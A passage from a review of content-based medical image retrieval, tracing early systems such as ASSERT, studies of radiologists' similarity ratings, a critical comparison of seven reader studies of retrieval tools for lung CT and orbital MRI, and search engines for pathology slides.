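Two diseases in ASSERT's archive illustrate the gap. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lung, and paraseptal emphysema destroys the tissue near its surface. In both, a CT image can show a cluster of small dark holes just inside the lung's outer boundary. Two such patches may have nearly the same brightness, co-occurrence matrix and distance from the boundary. A radiologist checks the holes' walls and arrangement, because thick walls and several layers suggest fibrosis, while thin walls and a single row suggest emphysema. ASSERT had no measurement for layers of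 holes. Roughly three-quarters of its search results were still correct for both diseases, so its measurements of the two were similar only some of the time.

*Computer Vision Techniques for Content-Based Image Retrieval from Large Medical Databases* (Kak and Pavlopoulou, 2000) describes how the ASSERT team tried to narrow the gap by adding a second set of measurements, modelled on the visual cues that physicians say they use. Müller and colleagues expected this specialisation to help because a system for one narrow field can include what doctors know about it.

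Better measurements cannot help when the image lacks the information needed to tell two conditions apart. Muramatsu (2018), in *Overview on subjective similarity of images for content-based medical image retrieval*, notes that cysts and fibroadenomas, two harmless kinds of breast lump, are almost indistinguishable on mammograms. Cysts are filled with fluid and fibroadenomas are solid, but both appear as smooth, pale ovals. Müller and colleagues call this loss of information between the real structure and its digital image the sensory gap. Another test, such as ultrasound, is needed to supply the missing information.

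### Search engines for every kind of scan

While ASSERT handled one organ, two European projects tried to search any medical image. IRMA (Image Retrieval in Medical Applications) started in Aachen in 2001, and medGIFT, a medical version of the GNU Image Finding Tool, started in Geneva in 2002. According to *Prototypes for Content-Based Image Retrieval in Clinical Practice* (2011), hand-drawn outlines take time, vary from one occasion to the next and are impractical for the number of images that hospitals now produce.

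IRMA sorted whole images by the type of scan, the direction of the view, the body region and the biological system examined. This takes little detail, and Müller and colleagues report that shrinking the images to 32 × 32 pixels did not harm the results. At that size, one pixel of a chest X-ray covers about a centimetre of the patient, which is fine enough to tell a chest from a hand but too coarse to show a small lung nodule.

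The software behind medGIFT weighted visual features the way text search weights words. A feature counted for more if it occurred often in an image, because it described that image well, and for less if it occurred in most of the collection, because it did little to distinguish one image from another. The black background of a CT scan, for example, should count for almost nothing. This weighting improves general searches, but it can undervalue a common feature that is important to a diagnosis.

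Both projects were better suited to organising archives than to diagnosis. Muramatsu separates these two purposes. For archives, similar images show the same body part in the same kind of scan, while for diagnosis they show the same abnormality. The first kind of similarity is still useful. Müller and colleagues cite a study in which 16% of image files were labelled with the wrong body region, and a search by appearance could find those files.

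Later developers tried to serve both purposes with one system. Valente, Costa and Silva (2013), in *Dicoogle, a Pacs Featuring Profiled Content Based Image Retrieval*, gave their software a general profile, which compared brightness, edges and simple shapes in any image, and one for mammograms, which also looked for microcalcifications. These tiny calcium deposits show up as white specks and can be an early sign of breast cancer. The software chose the profile based on the file's label. Valente and colleagues had not yet established whether either profile's measure of similarity was clinically valid.

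### What was missing in 2004

Müller and colleagues found dozens of proposals for medical image retrieval but very little evidence of how well they worked. Most papers contained no evaluation. Others showed the results of one or two sample searches, which the developers could choose to make their system look good. Real collections were often tiny, some with as few as 15 scans, and ASSERT's, with 312 images, was among the larger specialised ones. Several collections with thousands of images were made up of simulated images, which can be used to test a system's speed but not the medical value of its results.

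Researchers also had no free, shared archive with agreed queries and correct answers, so they could not compare systems fairly. No one had compared different sets of measurements on the same images or published a proper usability study with doctors. But ImageCLEF, a public benchmark, soon offered four teaching collections with more than 50,000 images, according to *Health care professionals' image use and search behaviour*, a survey whose results helped to set the benchmark's queries. Some of the health professionals surveyed said that searching for similar cases would help them with diagnosis.

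### Asking radiologists what looks alike

Kunio Doi's group at the University of Chicago measured directly which images radiologists find similar. In *Investigation of new psychophysical measures for evaluation of similar images*, Katsuragawa, Doi and colleagues (2003) used CT scans of 76 confirmed cancers and 413 confirmed benign nodules from a lung cancer screening programme. Ten radiologists rated the similarity of 240 pairs of nodules from 0 to 3, with fractions allowed.

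The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict the average rating. According to Muramatsu, the network received three measurements for each of the two nodules: the diameter, the CT brightness and how evenly the brightness changes from the centre outwards. The seventh input was the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two images. The researchers trained the network on 239 pairs, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every pair had been used for testing once.

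The network's predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The plain distance between measurements had a lower correlation. The network accounted for about half of the variation in the ratings (0.72² ≈ 0.52). This is a good result for a tool with seven inputs, but many of its best matches would still have looked wrong to the radiologists.

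El-Naqa and colleagues used a similar approach for clusters of microcalcifications in the breast. Six observers rated how similarly the microcalcifications in pairs of clusters were arranged, on a 10-point scale. One model discarded clearly dissimilar pairs, and a second scored the rest. Together they retrieved similar clusters more precisely than a single model or Euclidean distance. Muramatsu's own group had breast radiologists rate 300 pairs of breast masses and 300 pairs of microcalcification clusters, and trained neural networks on the average ratings.

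### How far radiologists agree

A model of this kind is only worth training if the ratings are stable. Nishikawa and colleagues tested this with 30 pairs of microcalcification images and four observers. When two of the observers repeated their ratings, agreement between their first and second ratings was only 0.51. It rose to 0.82 when they chose the more similar of two pairs, which is an easier judgment. But agreement between different observers was only 0.39 for ratings and 0.37 for choices. Each observer seemed to have a consistent idea of similarity that the others did not fully share.

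Averages are much steadier. In a study by Muramatsu and colleagues with 114 pairs, the ratings of two individual breast radiologists had an average correlation of 0.36. The average rating of 13 breast radiologists and that of ten general radiologists had a correlation of 0.85. A standard formula in the theory of measurement, the Spearman–Brown formula, shows why. If single ratings have a correlation of r, the averages of two groups of k people should have a correlation of

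R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.36 and k = 13, R is 0.88, close to what the researchers found. Individual differences cancel out, leaving what the group has in common.

Muramatsu concludes that radiologists share a robust concept of similarity, and experiments with other lesions support this. Li, Kumazawa and colleagues (*Investigation of Subjective Similarity for Pairs of Images*, 2008) found that radiologists could reproducibly rate the similarity of patterns of diffuse lung disease. Kumazawa, Muramatsu and colleagues (*Comparison of the Subjective Similarity for Pairs of Lesions*, 2007) asked whether a pair of breast masses looked more alike than a pair of lung nodules. The resulting rankings correlated closely (0.89 to 0.97) with the ratings the pairs had received separately. In a related experiment, however, Muramatsu's group had chosen eight pairs of each type of breast lesion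 that covered the whole similarity scale and on which earlier raters had agreed well, so ordinary pairs would be harder to rank.

In the same 114-pair study, the average ratings of ten people who were not radiologists correlated at 0.82 with those of the breast radiologists, almost as high as the general radiologists' average. Much of what the ratings measure is therefore visible without medical training. A search trained on them may find images that look right to almost everyone but miss the small detail that an expert would use to tell a cancer from a benign lump.

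And a tool serves one doctor at a time, whose idea of similarity may be far from the average. One solution is to let the user correct the search, which engineers call relevance feedback. Cho and colleagues, whose work on breast ultrasound Muramatsu describes, moved the query's measurements towards the images that radiologists had rated as similar. In its usual form, the calculation is

q′ = α·q + β·r − γ·n

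where q is the original query, r is the average of the relevant images, n is the average of the irrelevant ones, and the weights α, β and γ set how far the query moves. The adjusted search returned images with higher similarity ratings. In 2004, Müller and colleagues had already argued against the common objection that doctors have no time for this, since marking a few images takes less than a minute.

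### Hundreds of pairs from a few dozen lesions

These studies used far fewer lesions than their pair counts suggest, because n lesions form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. El-Naqa's 435 pairs came from 30 clusters. In a later study by Muramatsu's group, eight physicians rated 351 pairs made from 27 breast masses. Rating every pair in an archive of 1,000 lesions would take almost half a million judgments from each reader.

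With so few lesions, an unusual one can distort the model. Muramatsu's network was trained on many pairs of spiculated masses, which have spikes radiating from their edges and are often cancers. Radiologists had rated these pairs as very similar, so the network tended to give a high score to any pair that included a spiculated mass, even if the other mass was quite different.

To avoid this, her group used the 27 masses to draw a map. A method called multidimensional scaling places each lesion at a point xᵢ so that the distances between points fit the ratings as closely as possible. In its simplest form, it minimises

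Σ (dᵢⱼ − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖)²

where dᵢⱼ is how different the raters found lesions i and j. On the resulting map, cysts and fibroadenomas lay close together and far from typical cancers. The researchers then trained a network to place new masses on a three-dimensional version of the map from their measurements alone. This was in effect an early embedding with only three numbers. More than 80% of the images it retrieved matched the query on whether the mass was benign or malignant. That is a much easier test than matching the exact disease, and cysts and fibroadenomas count as correct matches for each other.

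Training examples were easier to get from radiology reports than from ratings. Ramos, Kockelkorn and colleagues (2016), in *Content-Based Image Retrieval by Metric Learning From Radiology Reports*, trained a system for interstitial lung disease to treat two scans as similar if their reports used similar words. This raised the average precision of its searches by up to 38%, with the largest gains where doctors had annotated few images. Muramatsu's group kept the ratings and replaced the hand-designed measurements with a convolutional neural network, which it first trained to tell benign masses from malignant ones. The network had few rated pairs to learn from, and in preliminary tests it performed about as well as the older methods.

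### Few tests of whether doctors benefited

Most of this work measured how well the software matched radiologists' ratings, and few researchers checked whether the retrieved images improved a diagnosis. An early exception was a system for microcalcifications by Sklansky and colleagues, which placed the new case on a map of benign and malignant ones and let the radiologist open the cases nearest to it. In a reader study, the system appeared to help radiologists separate benign from malignant clusters. But the map also marked the area where biopsy was advisable, which was close to a recommendation, so the effect of the similar images cannot be separated from the effect of that marking.

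*Does A Cbir System Really Impact Decisions Of Physicians* (2013), which describes a test with residents and radiologists, reports that the great majority of earlier projects never checked whether specialists found the systems useful. When researchers did involve doctors, they often measured search results rather than diagnostic accuracy. In a test of the KHRESMOI search engine in Geneva and Vienna, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Specialist imaging search tool shows promise* (2015), researchers counted a search as successful if it found at least one relevant result, whether or not the participant would have reached the right diagnosis. Eight of the 11 participants were interns or residents, and only two were more senior radiologists.

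## Do retrieved cases make radiologists more accurate or faster?

Seven reader studies published between 2021 and 2025 tested neural-network retrieval tools with doctors reading CT or MRI scans. Six dealt with interstitial lung disease and similar conditions, and the seventh with masses in the orbit. Readers were more accurate with the tool in all seven, but the gain ranged from less than two percentage points to 55. Some readers became faster and others slower.

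### Readers with nothing else to consult

The largest gain comes from a study at the University Hospital in Erlangen. In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*, Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues (2021) gave 50 lung CTs to three final-year medical students and three radiology residents. The readers first diagnosed the scans without help. Two months later they read them again, in random order, using Similar Patient Search, a product of the equipment maker Siemens Healthineers. It searches with a marked region of interest and lists results by disease. It also has textbook articles on each disease and lets readers filter by clinical facts, such as whether the patient smokes.

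With the tool, the students' accuracy rose from 30.0% to 85.3% and the residents' from 60.7% to 93.3%, so the students with the tool were more accurate than the residents without it.

Readers could enter up to three diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if any of the three was right. The gains were about as large on a second score that deducted points for extra guesses, so the first score does not seem to have favoured a tool that supplies a list of diseases. The choice of cases probably mattered more. Pogarell and colleagues selected only patients whose diseases were in the tool's archive, then picked representative scans. The unaided readers also had no books or internet, so they could only guess when they saw an unfamiliar pattern, and any good reference would have helped them.

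In *AI co-pilot*, Haubold, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested a prototype of the same product at the University Hospital in Essen. Five residents with 6 to 26 months of CT experience read 50 scans, most of them showing rare diseases, and chose up to three diagnoses per scan from a list of 85. Without any references, they included the right diagnosis for an average of 9.2 scans (8.6 according to the paper's results table). At least three months later, with the tool, they did so for 16.8. That is over 80% more, but they still missed two-thirds of the diagnoses. One resident got only one more scan right with the tool, while two others each got at least 13 more.

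Residents using essentially the same software were right in 93% of cases in Erlangen and 34% in Essen. The Erlangen residents had at least three years of experience, knew each patient's main symptoms and could filter the results by them. The Essen residents knew only the patient's age and sex. Their cases were a random half of a collection that a chest radiologist had assembled to cover as many complex lung diseases as possible. The accuracy measured in each study therefore reflects the readers, the cases and the available information at least as much as the software.

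### Readers with their usual references

Several studies let readers consult their usual references in both conditions, which sets a higher bar for the tool.

*Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis* (Choe, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) tested a tool that doesn't need a marked region. It measures the extent and distribution of each abnormal pattern across the lungs and shows the three most similar scans with their diagnoses. The archive held scans from 288 patients with one of four types of interstitial lung disease, and 80 of these patients served as test cases. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the eight readers were radiologists, radiology residents and physicians from other specialties. They read the cases without the tool and again two weeks later with it. Rumberger and colleagues count this among the studies that compared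 retrieval with ordinary references.

Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 60.9%, and all eight readers improved. The gain was about 20 percentage points for usual interstitial pneumonia, a pattern of lung scarring, and 19 for nonspecific interstitial pneumonia, a more uniform type of inflammation and scarring. Since the overall gain was 15 points, accuracy must have risen less for the other two diseases. The archive had only 40 and 49 patients with those diseases, compared with about 100 for each of the others, so the software had fewer good matches to retrieve.

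A four-disease archive also narrows the reader's choices. In one example, four readers first diagnosed a case of nonspecific interstitial pneumonia as either smoking-related lung disease or chronic hypersensitivity pneumonitis, an allergic lung disease. All three retrieved scans showed nonspecific interstitial pneumonia, and all four readers switched to that diagnosis, which was correct. But the archive contained no smoking-related disease, so the tool could not have retrieved an example of it. This restriction could only help in the test, where every patient had one of the four diseases, but in a clinic it could lead a reader away from the right diagnosis.

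Agreement between the readers also improved, from a kappa of 0.32 to 0.47, perhaps partly because everyone saw the same three scans for each patient. In the Essen study, where each resident marked a region and so got different results, kappa rose less, from 0.17 to 0.25. Accuracy also rose in both studies, so the readers were not simply agreeing on more mistakes.

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of content-based image retrieval on the accuracy and inter-reader agreement*, asked readers to judge how well each scan fitted the pattern of usual interstitial pneumonia (UIP). A clear UIP pattern in the right clinical context can spare the patient a surgical lung biopsy. Accuracy and agreement both improved with retrieval across levels of experience. Accounts of the study's size conflict. Spada and colleagues list nine readers and 100 test cases from a collection of 587 patients,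 while a summary on the website of the software company Coreline Soft gives three radiologists and 321 scans. According to that summary, the tool helped most with scans of intermediate likelihood.

### The Vienna study and its "overall" accuracy

Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, tried to reproduce ordinary hospital work. Four residents and four experienced radiologists, none of them chest specialists, read lung CTs at a hospital workstation and could look up whatever they wanted. Each read 27 cases without the retrieval system and then, 9 to 15 months later, 27 different cases with it. The 108 scans covered 21 lung diagnoses and included eight normal scans.

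When radiologists looked something up, their accuracy rose from 34.7% to 42.2% (p = 0.083), which the researchers report as "overall" accuracy. If the tool made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. Over all readings, accuracy rose from 44.9% (97 of 216 correct) to 46.7% (100 of 214).

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Looked something up | 34.7% of 95 readings | 42.2% of 154 readings |
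| Looked nothing up | 52.9% of 121 readings | 58.3% of 60 readings |
| All readings | 44.9% of 216 readings | 46.7% of 214 readings |

Accuracy rose by more than five points both in readings where radiologists looked things up and in readings where they didn't, but by less than two points overall. This happened because radiologists looked things up in 72% of readings with the tool, compared with 43% without it, so the two groups no longer contained the same kinds of cases.

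Most of the reported rise in accuracy could have occurred even if the tool changed no diagnosis and only made radiologists search more often. Without the tool, they got 64 of 121 readings right when they looked nothing up and 33 of 95 when they did. If the tool led them to search in 60 more readings of middling difficulty, 29 of them correct, accuracy without a search would rise from 53% to 57%, because the easiest cases would remain in that group. Accuracy with a search would rise from 35% to 40%, because the added cases would be easier than those already there. The total would still be 97 of 216. Medical statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon.

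Accuracy may have barely changed because the tool's archive did not yet have carefully checked diagnoses attached to its cases. The radiologist still had to work out the disease from the pattern, which is often the hard part of diagnosing ILD.

The result on speed was clearer. After adjusting for the reader, their experience and whether they looked anything up, Röhrich and colleagues estimated that reading time fell by 31.3%. The unadjusted average fell by 20%, from 279 to 222 seconds. However, everyone used the tool in the second round, when they had months more experience and already knew the study's procedure. Reading time also fell from 186 to 115 seconds when readers looked nothing up, and the tool cannot have sped up those readings. Some of that drop occurred because harder cases moved to the group in which readers looked something up, and some probably came from practice.

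### A small study with a misleading comparison

Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, tested the Siemens product with two residents at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. The test used two sets of 14 scans, which covered common types of ILD and included four normal scans. The residents could consult other sources throughout.

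| Session | Cases | Use of the tool | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Set 1 | Not allowed | 10 of 28 (35.7%) |
| B | Set 2 | Optional | 15 of 28 (53.6%) |
| C | Set 1 again | Required | 13 of 28 (46.4%) |
| D | Set 2 again | Optional | 15 of 28 (53.6%) |

The researchers mainly compare sessions A and D, between which accuracy rose from 35.7% to 53.6% (p = 0.302). Those sessions used different patients, so the second set may have been easier. Sessions A and C used the same patients, and the residents gained three correct diagnoses out of 28. All three came from one resident, while the other got five of 14 right both times. The researchers conclude that the software improves accuracy and confidence, but there were too few readings to establish this.

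The confidence result has the same problem. The residents reported high confidence in 32% of readings in session A and 50% in session D. In sessions A and C, which used the same patients, they reported high confidence in nine of 28 readings both times, though low-confidence readings fell from 13 to eight.

An expert chest radiologist also read all 28 scans with the tool and found the results relevant to the diagnosis in 27. The residents found them relevant in 11 of 28 readings when they had to use the tool, and in about 60% when they could choose whether to use it. Böttcher and colleagues had expected the residents to benefit most. They suggest that less experienced readers may find the retrieved cases harder to interpret.

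### 36 radiologists and 48 orbital masses

The Berlin study of orbital masses has the strongest design of the seven and by far the most readers. Rumberger and colleagues randomly recruited 36 radiologists from the Charité's radiology department, including 16 residents and ten senior radiologists. Twenty-eight had little or no experience with orbital MRI, as is typical of people who would need such a tool.

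The researchers drew 48 patients at random from 142 recent cases and divided them into six sets of eight, with eight different diseases in each set. Each radiologist read one set. Half the radiologists could use the tool only for the first four cases, and the other half only for the last four. Six radiologists read each case, three with the tool and three without. All of them could use Radiopaedia, Google and other references throughout.

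This produced 288 readings, 144 in each condition:

| | Tool unavailable | Tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 91 (63.19%) | 106 (73.61%) |
| Average reading time | 260 seconds | 257 seconds |
| Readings in which the radiologist used any reference | 101 (70%) | 133 (92%) |
| Readings in which the radiologist was confident | 106 (74%) | 112 (78%) |

Accuracy was 10.4 percentage points higher when the tool was available, and reading time was almost unchanged. The accuracy gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, against the usual threshold of 0.05). A simple calculation that treats all 288 readings as independent gives a plausible range for the gain of about zero to 21 points. The tool probably improved accuracy, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

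Radiologists' confidence rose less than their accuracy when they used the tool. Without it, they were confident in 74% of readings but correct in only 63%. With it, they were confident in 78% and correct in 74%, so their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

Results varied between cases and between radiologists. Accuracy was higher with the tool for 21 of the 48 cases, unchanged for 18 and lower for nine. In three of those nine, two out of three readers were correct without the tool and none out of three with it. Among the radiologists, 15 did better with the tool, 16 did equally well and five did worse. With so few readings per case and per radiologist, many of these differences will be due to chance.

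The test probably favoured the tool, because every disease in the test was also in the archive and the patients came from one of the hospitals that had supplied the archive's cases. But it also put the tool at a disadvantage, because each radiologist had only a short tutorial and four test cases in which to get used to it.

### Having the tool and using it

Rumberger and colleagues put most emphasis on a different comparison, which groups the readings by the references the radiologist actually used:

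| References used | Correct diagnoses | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Usual references only | 57 of 102 (55.88%) | 334 seconds |
| Retrieval tool only | 72 of 102 (70.59%) | 236 seconds |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83.33%) | 396 seconds |

These figures favor the tool much more, but they are weaker evidence of its effect because the researchers controlled only when the tool was available. The radiologists chose when to use it, and their choices were not random. Accuracy is 15 points higher with the tool alone and 27 points higher with both, and reading time is 29% lower with the tool alone.

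The table omits 54 readings in which the radiologist used no reference. Rumberger and colleagues excluded them from the comparison because radiologists skipped references only when they recognised the disease immediately. Subtracting the table's figures from the totals shows that about 80% of these readings were correct and that they took only about 80 seconds each. This exclusion is a problem because 43 of the 54 readings came from the condition without the tool and only 11 from the condition with it. The tool was one click away, so radiologists opened it even for cases they would otherwise have diagnosed from memory.

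As a result, the group that used only the usual references had lost most of its easy cases, while the groups that used the tool had kept most of theirs. Consistent with this, the radiologists rated 28% of cases as easy when they used only the usual references and 35% when they used only the tool.

Radiologists used the tool in 132 readings and got 97 right. As a rough correction, suppose they would otherwise have diagnosed 32 of these without any reference and got 80% of those right. Their accuracy in the other 100 readings would then be about 71%, compared with 56% for the usual references. So the tool may well have added about 15 points in cases that radiologists would have looked up anyway. Across all cases, its effect is still the 10 points from the comparison by availability, which is the better guide to what a department could expect from installing it.

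The 83.33% accuracy for readings that used both kinds of reference is the least reliable figure, because it comes from 30 readings, 21 of them by residents. Radiologists chose to keep searching in these cases and spent the most time on them, so the result could reflect greater care, or cases in which a second source was particularly informative. It doesn't show that making every radiologist consult both would raise accuracy to 83%.

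The time saving has the same weakness. Quick, easy cases lowered the average time with the tool but were missing from the average with the usual references. When all readings are included, the difference is three seconds. The tool probably shortened searches radiologists would have made anyway and prompted others they would have skipped, so the two effects cancelled out.

### Why the results differ so much

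Where possible, the table below uses all the readings in each condition and the same patients or a balanced set of patients. A dash means no figure is given.

| Study | Readers and test cases | References allowed without the tool | Accuracy without and with the tool | Time per case without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 students, 3 residents; 50 lung CTs | None | Students 30% → 85%; residents 61% → 93% | Not measured |
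| Haubold and colleagues | 5 residents; 50 lung CTs | None | 18% → 34% | 205 → 251 s |
| Choe and colleagues | 8 doctors; 80 lung CTs | Usual references | 46% → 61% | – |
| Park and colleagues | 9 readers; 100 lung CTs (figures from Spada and colleagues) | – | Higher with the tool | – |
| Röhrich and colleagues | 8 radiologists; 108 lung CTs | Usual references | 45% → 47% | 279 → 222 s |
| Böttcher and colleagues | 2 residents; 14 lung CTs read twice | Usual references | 36% → 46% | 166 → 145 s (medians) |
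| Rumberger and colleagues | 36 radiologists; 48 orbital MRIs | Usual references | 63% → 74% | 260 → 257 s |

The gains varied partly because readers had different references available without the tool. Gains ranged from 15 to 55 points when readers had no other references, and from 2 to 15 points when they had their usual ones. Haubold and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show whether the tool is better than a well-written book.

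The Siemens product also includes Thieme reference articles, which makes the effect of the retrieved images harder to isolate. A reader might recognise the patient's disease from the images, or might only get the name of a disease from them and then find the decisive sign in an article. Neither German study separated these two effects. A fair test would give the control group the same articles with an ordinary text search.

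The choice of test cases also affects the results. Rare diseases leave more room for improvement, but retrieval can help only if the archive contains them. The researchers in Erlangen, Seoul and Berlin made sure that their archives contained every disease in the test. Choe and colleagues even took their test cases from the archive. Böttcher and colleagues point out that software tends to do better on scans it has already processed than on new ones.

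In every study except the one in Berlin, readers worked first without the tool and then with it. In Seoul, they saw the same patients again after only two weeks. Haubold and colleagues tried to rule out an order effect by having three residents reread the cases without the tool a year later. Their scores did not rise significantly from the previous round, which the researchers took as evidence against a learning effect. The residents then read the cases again with the tool on the same day, and their scores rose significantly. This last comparison rules out learning over several months, but the readings with the tool had the advantage of being an immediate second look.

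Companies or developers had a stake in most of the studies. Siemens employees co-wrote the Erlangen and Essen papers, and a Thieme employee also co-wrote the Essen paper. Contextflow employees helped write the Vienna paper. The Seoul study used an algorithm from Coreline Soft, according to the company's *Deep learning based ILD diagnosis by chest CT*. Rumberger and colleagues disclose that five authors could profit if the Berlin tool is licensed. Such interests can influence which cases researchers choose and which figures they put in the abstract, but they were not consistently associated with better results. The Vienna study, in which Contextflow was directly involved, found the smallest gain in accuracy.

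### Do beginners benefit most?

The Erlangen and Seoul studies don't clearly show that retrieved cases help beginners more than experts. In Erlangen, the students gained 55 points and the residents 33, but the residents started at 61% and so could have gained at most 39. In Seoul, the difference was small. Diagnostic Imaging's *Deep learning can improve the diagnostic accuracy of interstitial lung disease* reports that, for scans with a definite UIP pattern, physicians from other specialties improved from 52% to 72% and radiology residents from 67% to 85%.

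In Vienna, neither group's accuracy changed much. The residents went from 48.1% to 48.6% and the experienced radiologists from 41.7% to 44.9%. In the researchers' model, the time savings were 27% for the residents and 35% for the experienced radiologists, though this difference could be due to chance.

The most surprising result comes from Berlin, where senior radiologists were right in 41% of readings with the usual references alone and 77% with the tool alone. Residents improved less, from 62% to 79%, and the accuracy of specialists who were not yet senior fell from 59% to 53%. It seems unlikely that a tool would help junior and senior radiologists but not those in between.

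These subgroups are small, and their results also depend on when each radiologist chose to look something up. Without the tool, residents used references in about 83% of readings and seniors in about 68%. The seniors' 41% may therefore come only from cases they could not diagnose unaided. When radiologists were grouped by experience with orbital MRI instead of rank, those with none improved from 52% to 77% and those with sufficient experience from 56% to 67%, but neither change was statistically significant. The studies do not support reserving retrieval for trainees.

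### When does it save time?

The effect on time depends largely on what the tool replaces. In Essen, the residents had no references in the first round, so the tool replaced nothing, and the average reading took 22% longer with it. In Vienna and Berlin, it often replaced a text search, and readings took less time or about the same time.

Familiarity also affects reading time. The Essen residents needed 77 seconds more per case with the tool during the first 25 cases but only 13 seconds more, or 7%, during the last 25. They also became 17% faster during the first round, when they had no tool. In Atlanta, the median time for the second set of patients fell by more than a third between sessions B and D, from 159 to 102.5 seconds, although the tool was optional in both. The Atlanta residents were seeing the same patients again, unlike the radiologists in Vienna, but the result shows how much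 time repetition alone can save.

In Böttcher and colleagues' study, the median time residents spent reading the patient's scan fell from 104 seconds in session A to 54 seconds in session C, while the time they spent on the tool and other references rose from 31 to 81 seconds. The residents had seen these scans six weeks earlier, which may explain why they needed less time with them. But if the tool caused the shift, residents could be spending much less time on the patient's own images even though their total reading time is similar.

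## How are pathology slides searched, and do the results help pathologists?

Software for searching pathology slides cuts each slide into small patches and embeds some or all of them. It then compares slides either patch by patch or by a single embedding that combines each slide's patches. In a reader study of one such tool, four pathologists who were shown the retrieved slides graded liver cancers much more accurately and found lymph-node metastases slightly more accurately than they did without them.

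### Too large to embed whole

A typical slide scanned at high magnification measures 100,000 × 100,000 pixels (Hegde, Hipp and colleagues, 2019, *Similar image search for histopathology*). Many image networks accept only images of 224 × 224 pixels. Shrinking the slide to that size would average about 446 × 446 original pixels into each new one, and a tumour 100 pixels across would fill a twentieth of a new pixel.

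Cutting the slide into patches keeps the detail, but one slide can produce thousands of them. The diagnosis also applies to the whole slide, while many patches show only muscle, fat or other healthy tissue. A patch of muscle from a cancer patient can closely match muscle from a healthy person, so a close match between two patches is weak evidence that the patients have the same disease.

With Google's SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), the pathologist marks the region of interest, and the software compares it with the image patches in the archive. Hegde and colleagues tested it on about a billion patches from prostate, breast, lung and colon slides. The median search took 1.3 seconds but needed 400 computers.

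SMILY's network was trained on everyday photographs rather than tissue. The researchers tested it on patches that pathologists had labelled with the feature shown, such as arteries, nerves or fat. For prostate tissue, at least one of the first five results showed the right feature in 62% of searches, compared with 44% for an older method that used hand-designed measurements and 28% for random retrieval. With tissue from three organs, SMILY scored 65% for finding the right feature but 40% for finding it in the right organ. It also did better than the older method (73% against 62%) at matching Gleason patterns, which pathologists use to grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands.

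In a second test, pathologists rated results without knowing whether SMILY or a random draw had chosen them. For prostate tissue, SMILY's results scored 62% for showing the same feature as the query, compared with 27% for the random ones. When the patches came from several organs, the pathologists could identify a result's organ only 32% of the time, because a small patch leaves out most of the surrounding tissue. Neither test involved making a diagnosis.

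### A mosaic of selected patches

*Yottixel* (Kalra, Choi and colleagues, 2019) searches with a whole slide instead of a marked region. It reduces each slide to a mosaic, a small set of representative patches. According to *Analysis and Validation of Image Search Engines in Histopathology* (Lahr, Alfasly and colleagues, 2024), Yottixel first groups the patches by colour, which roughly separates kinds of tissue because they take up the stains differently. It then groups the patches of each colour by position and takes a few from every group. This leaves 70 to 100 patches, and nobody has to mark or label anything.

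A network embeds these patches, and Yottixel turns each embedding into a barcode by recording, roughly, whether the numbers rise or fall from one to the next. The embedding (0.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9) rises, falls and rises, so its barcode is 101. Barcodes need little storage, and a computer can compare two of them very quickly by counting the positions at which they differ, known as the Hamming distance H. The distance between a query slide Q and an archive slide S is then

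D(Q, S) = median over all q in Q of [ min over all s in S of H(q, s) ]

For each patch of the query slide, the software finds the distance to the most similar patch in the archive slide. The median of these distances is the distance between the two slides. If five patches have distances of 10, 12, 15, 18 and 90, the slide distance is 15. The median prevents one odd patch, such as a fold in the tissue, from spoiling a good match. But a single patch of tumour in an otherwise healthy lymph node would also have little effect on the median, even though that patch decides the diagnosis.

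Two later search engines, SISH and RetCCL, build on Yottixel's mosaic. SISH gives each patch an additional whole-number code and stores the codes in a tree, so that in theory a search takes hardly any longer in a large archive than in a small one. RetCCL groups patches by their embeddings instead of their colours, so it must embed every patch before choosing any. Both engines then discard the retrieved patches that seem least likely to be good matches. Lahr and colleagues object that this step turns the search into a vote among patches instead of a comparison of two whole slides.

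### One embedding for the whole slide

Instead of choosing patches, software can merge all of a slide's patch embeddings into one. A common way is to take a weighted average:

Z = Σⱼ βⱼ hⱼ, where Σⱼ βⱼ = 1

Here hⱼ is the embedding of patch j and βⱼ is its weight. In a plain average all the weights are equal, so one tumour patch among 1,000 contributes 0.1% of the result. With a technique called attention, a network learns the weights during training and might give that patch half the total weight.

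CONCH, a widely used pathology network, embeds single patches, so researchers have to combine its embeddings to represent a whole slide. CHIEF and TITAN are slide networks, which do the combining themselves. *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 502 slides of lung, kidney and breast cancer. With plain averages of CONCH embeddings, a majority vote over the first five results was right for 60% of queries. With a Yottixel mosaic of CONCH patches, it was right for 90%. CHIEF scored 78%, though it also uses a different patch network.

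### Sixteen tokens per slide

Wang and colleagues' own system, PathSearch, combines the two approaches. It represents every slide, whatever its size, with 16 tokens. Each token is a different weighted average of all the slide's patches, so one might represent mostly tumour and another mostly scar tissue. During training, a penalty for similar tokens keeps them from all representing the same thing.

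PathSearch also merges the 16 tokens into a single slide embedding. It was trained to place this embedding close to that of the slide's pathology report, much as CLIP matches pictures with captions. The training set contained 6,926 slides, and a language model had shortened each report to at most 77 words.

A search uses both representations. The software turns the tokens into barcodes and compares them with Yottixel's median rule. It also measures the Euclidean distance between the slide embeddings, puts the two distances on the same scale and adds them:

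D = D_tokens + β · D_slide

where β sets the weight of the slide embedding. The tokens add little to the accuracy of the search. Including them improved the scores by between 1.2% and 1.6% on average over eight tasks, and for lymph nodes the first result was right very slightly more often without them.

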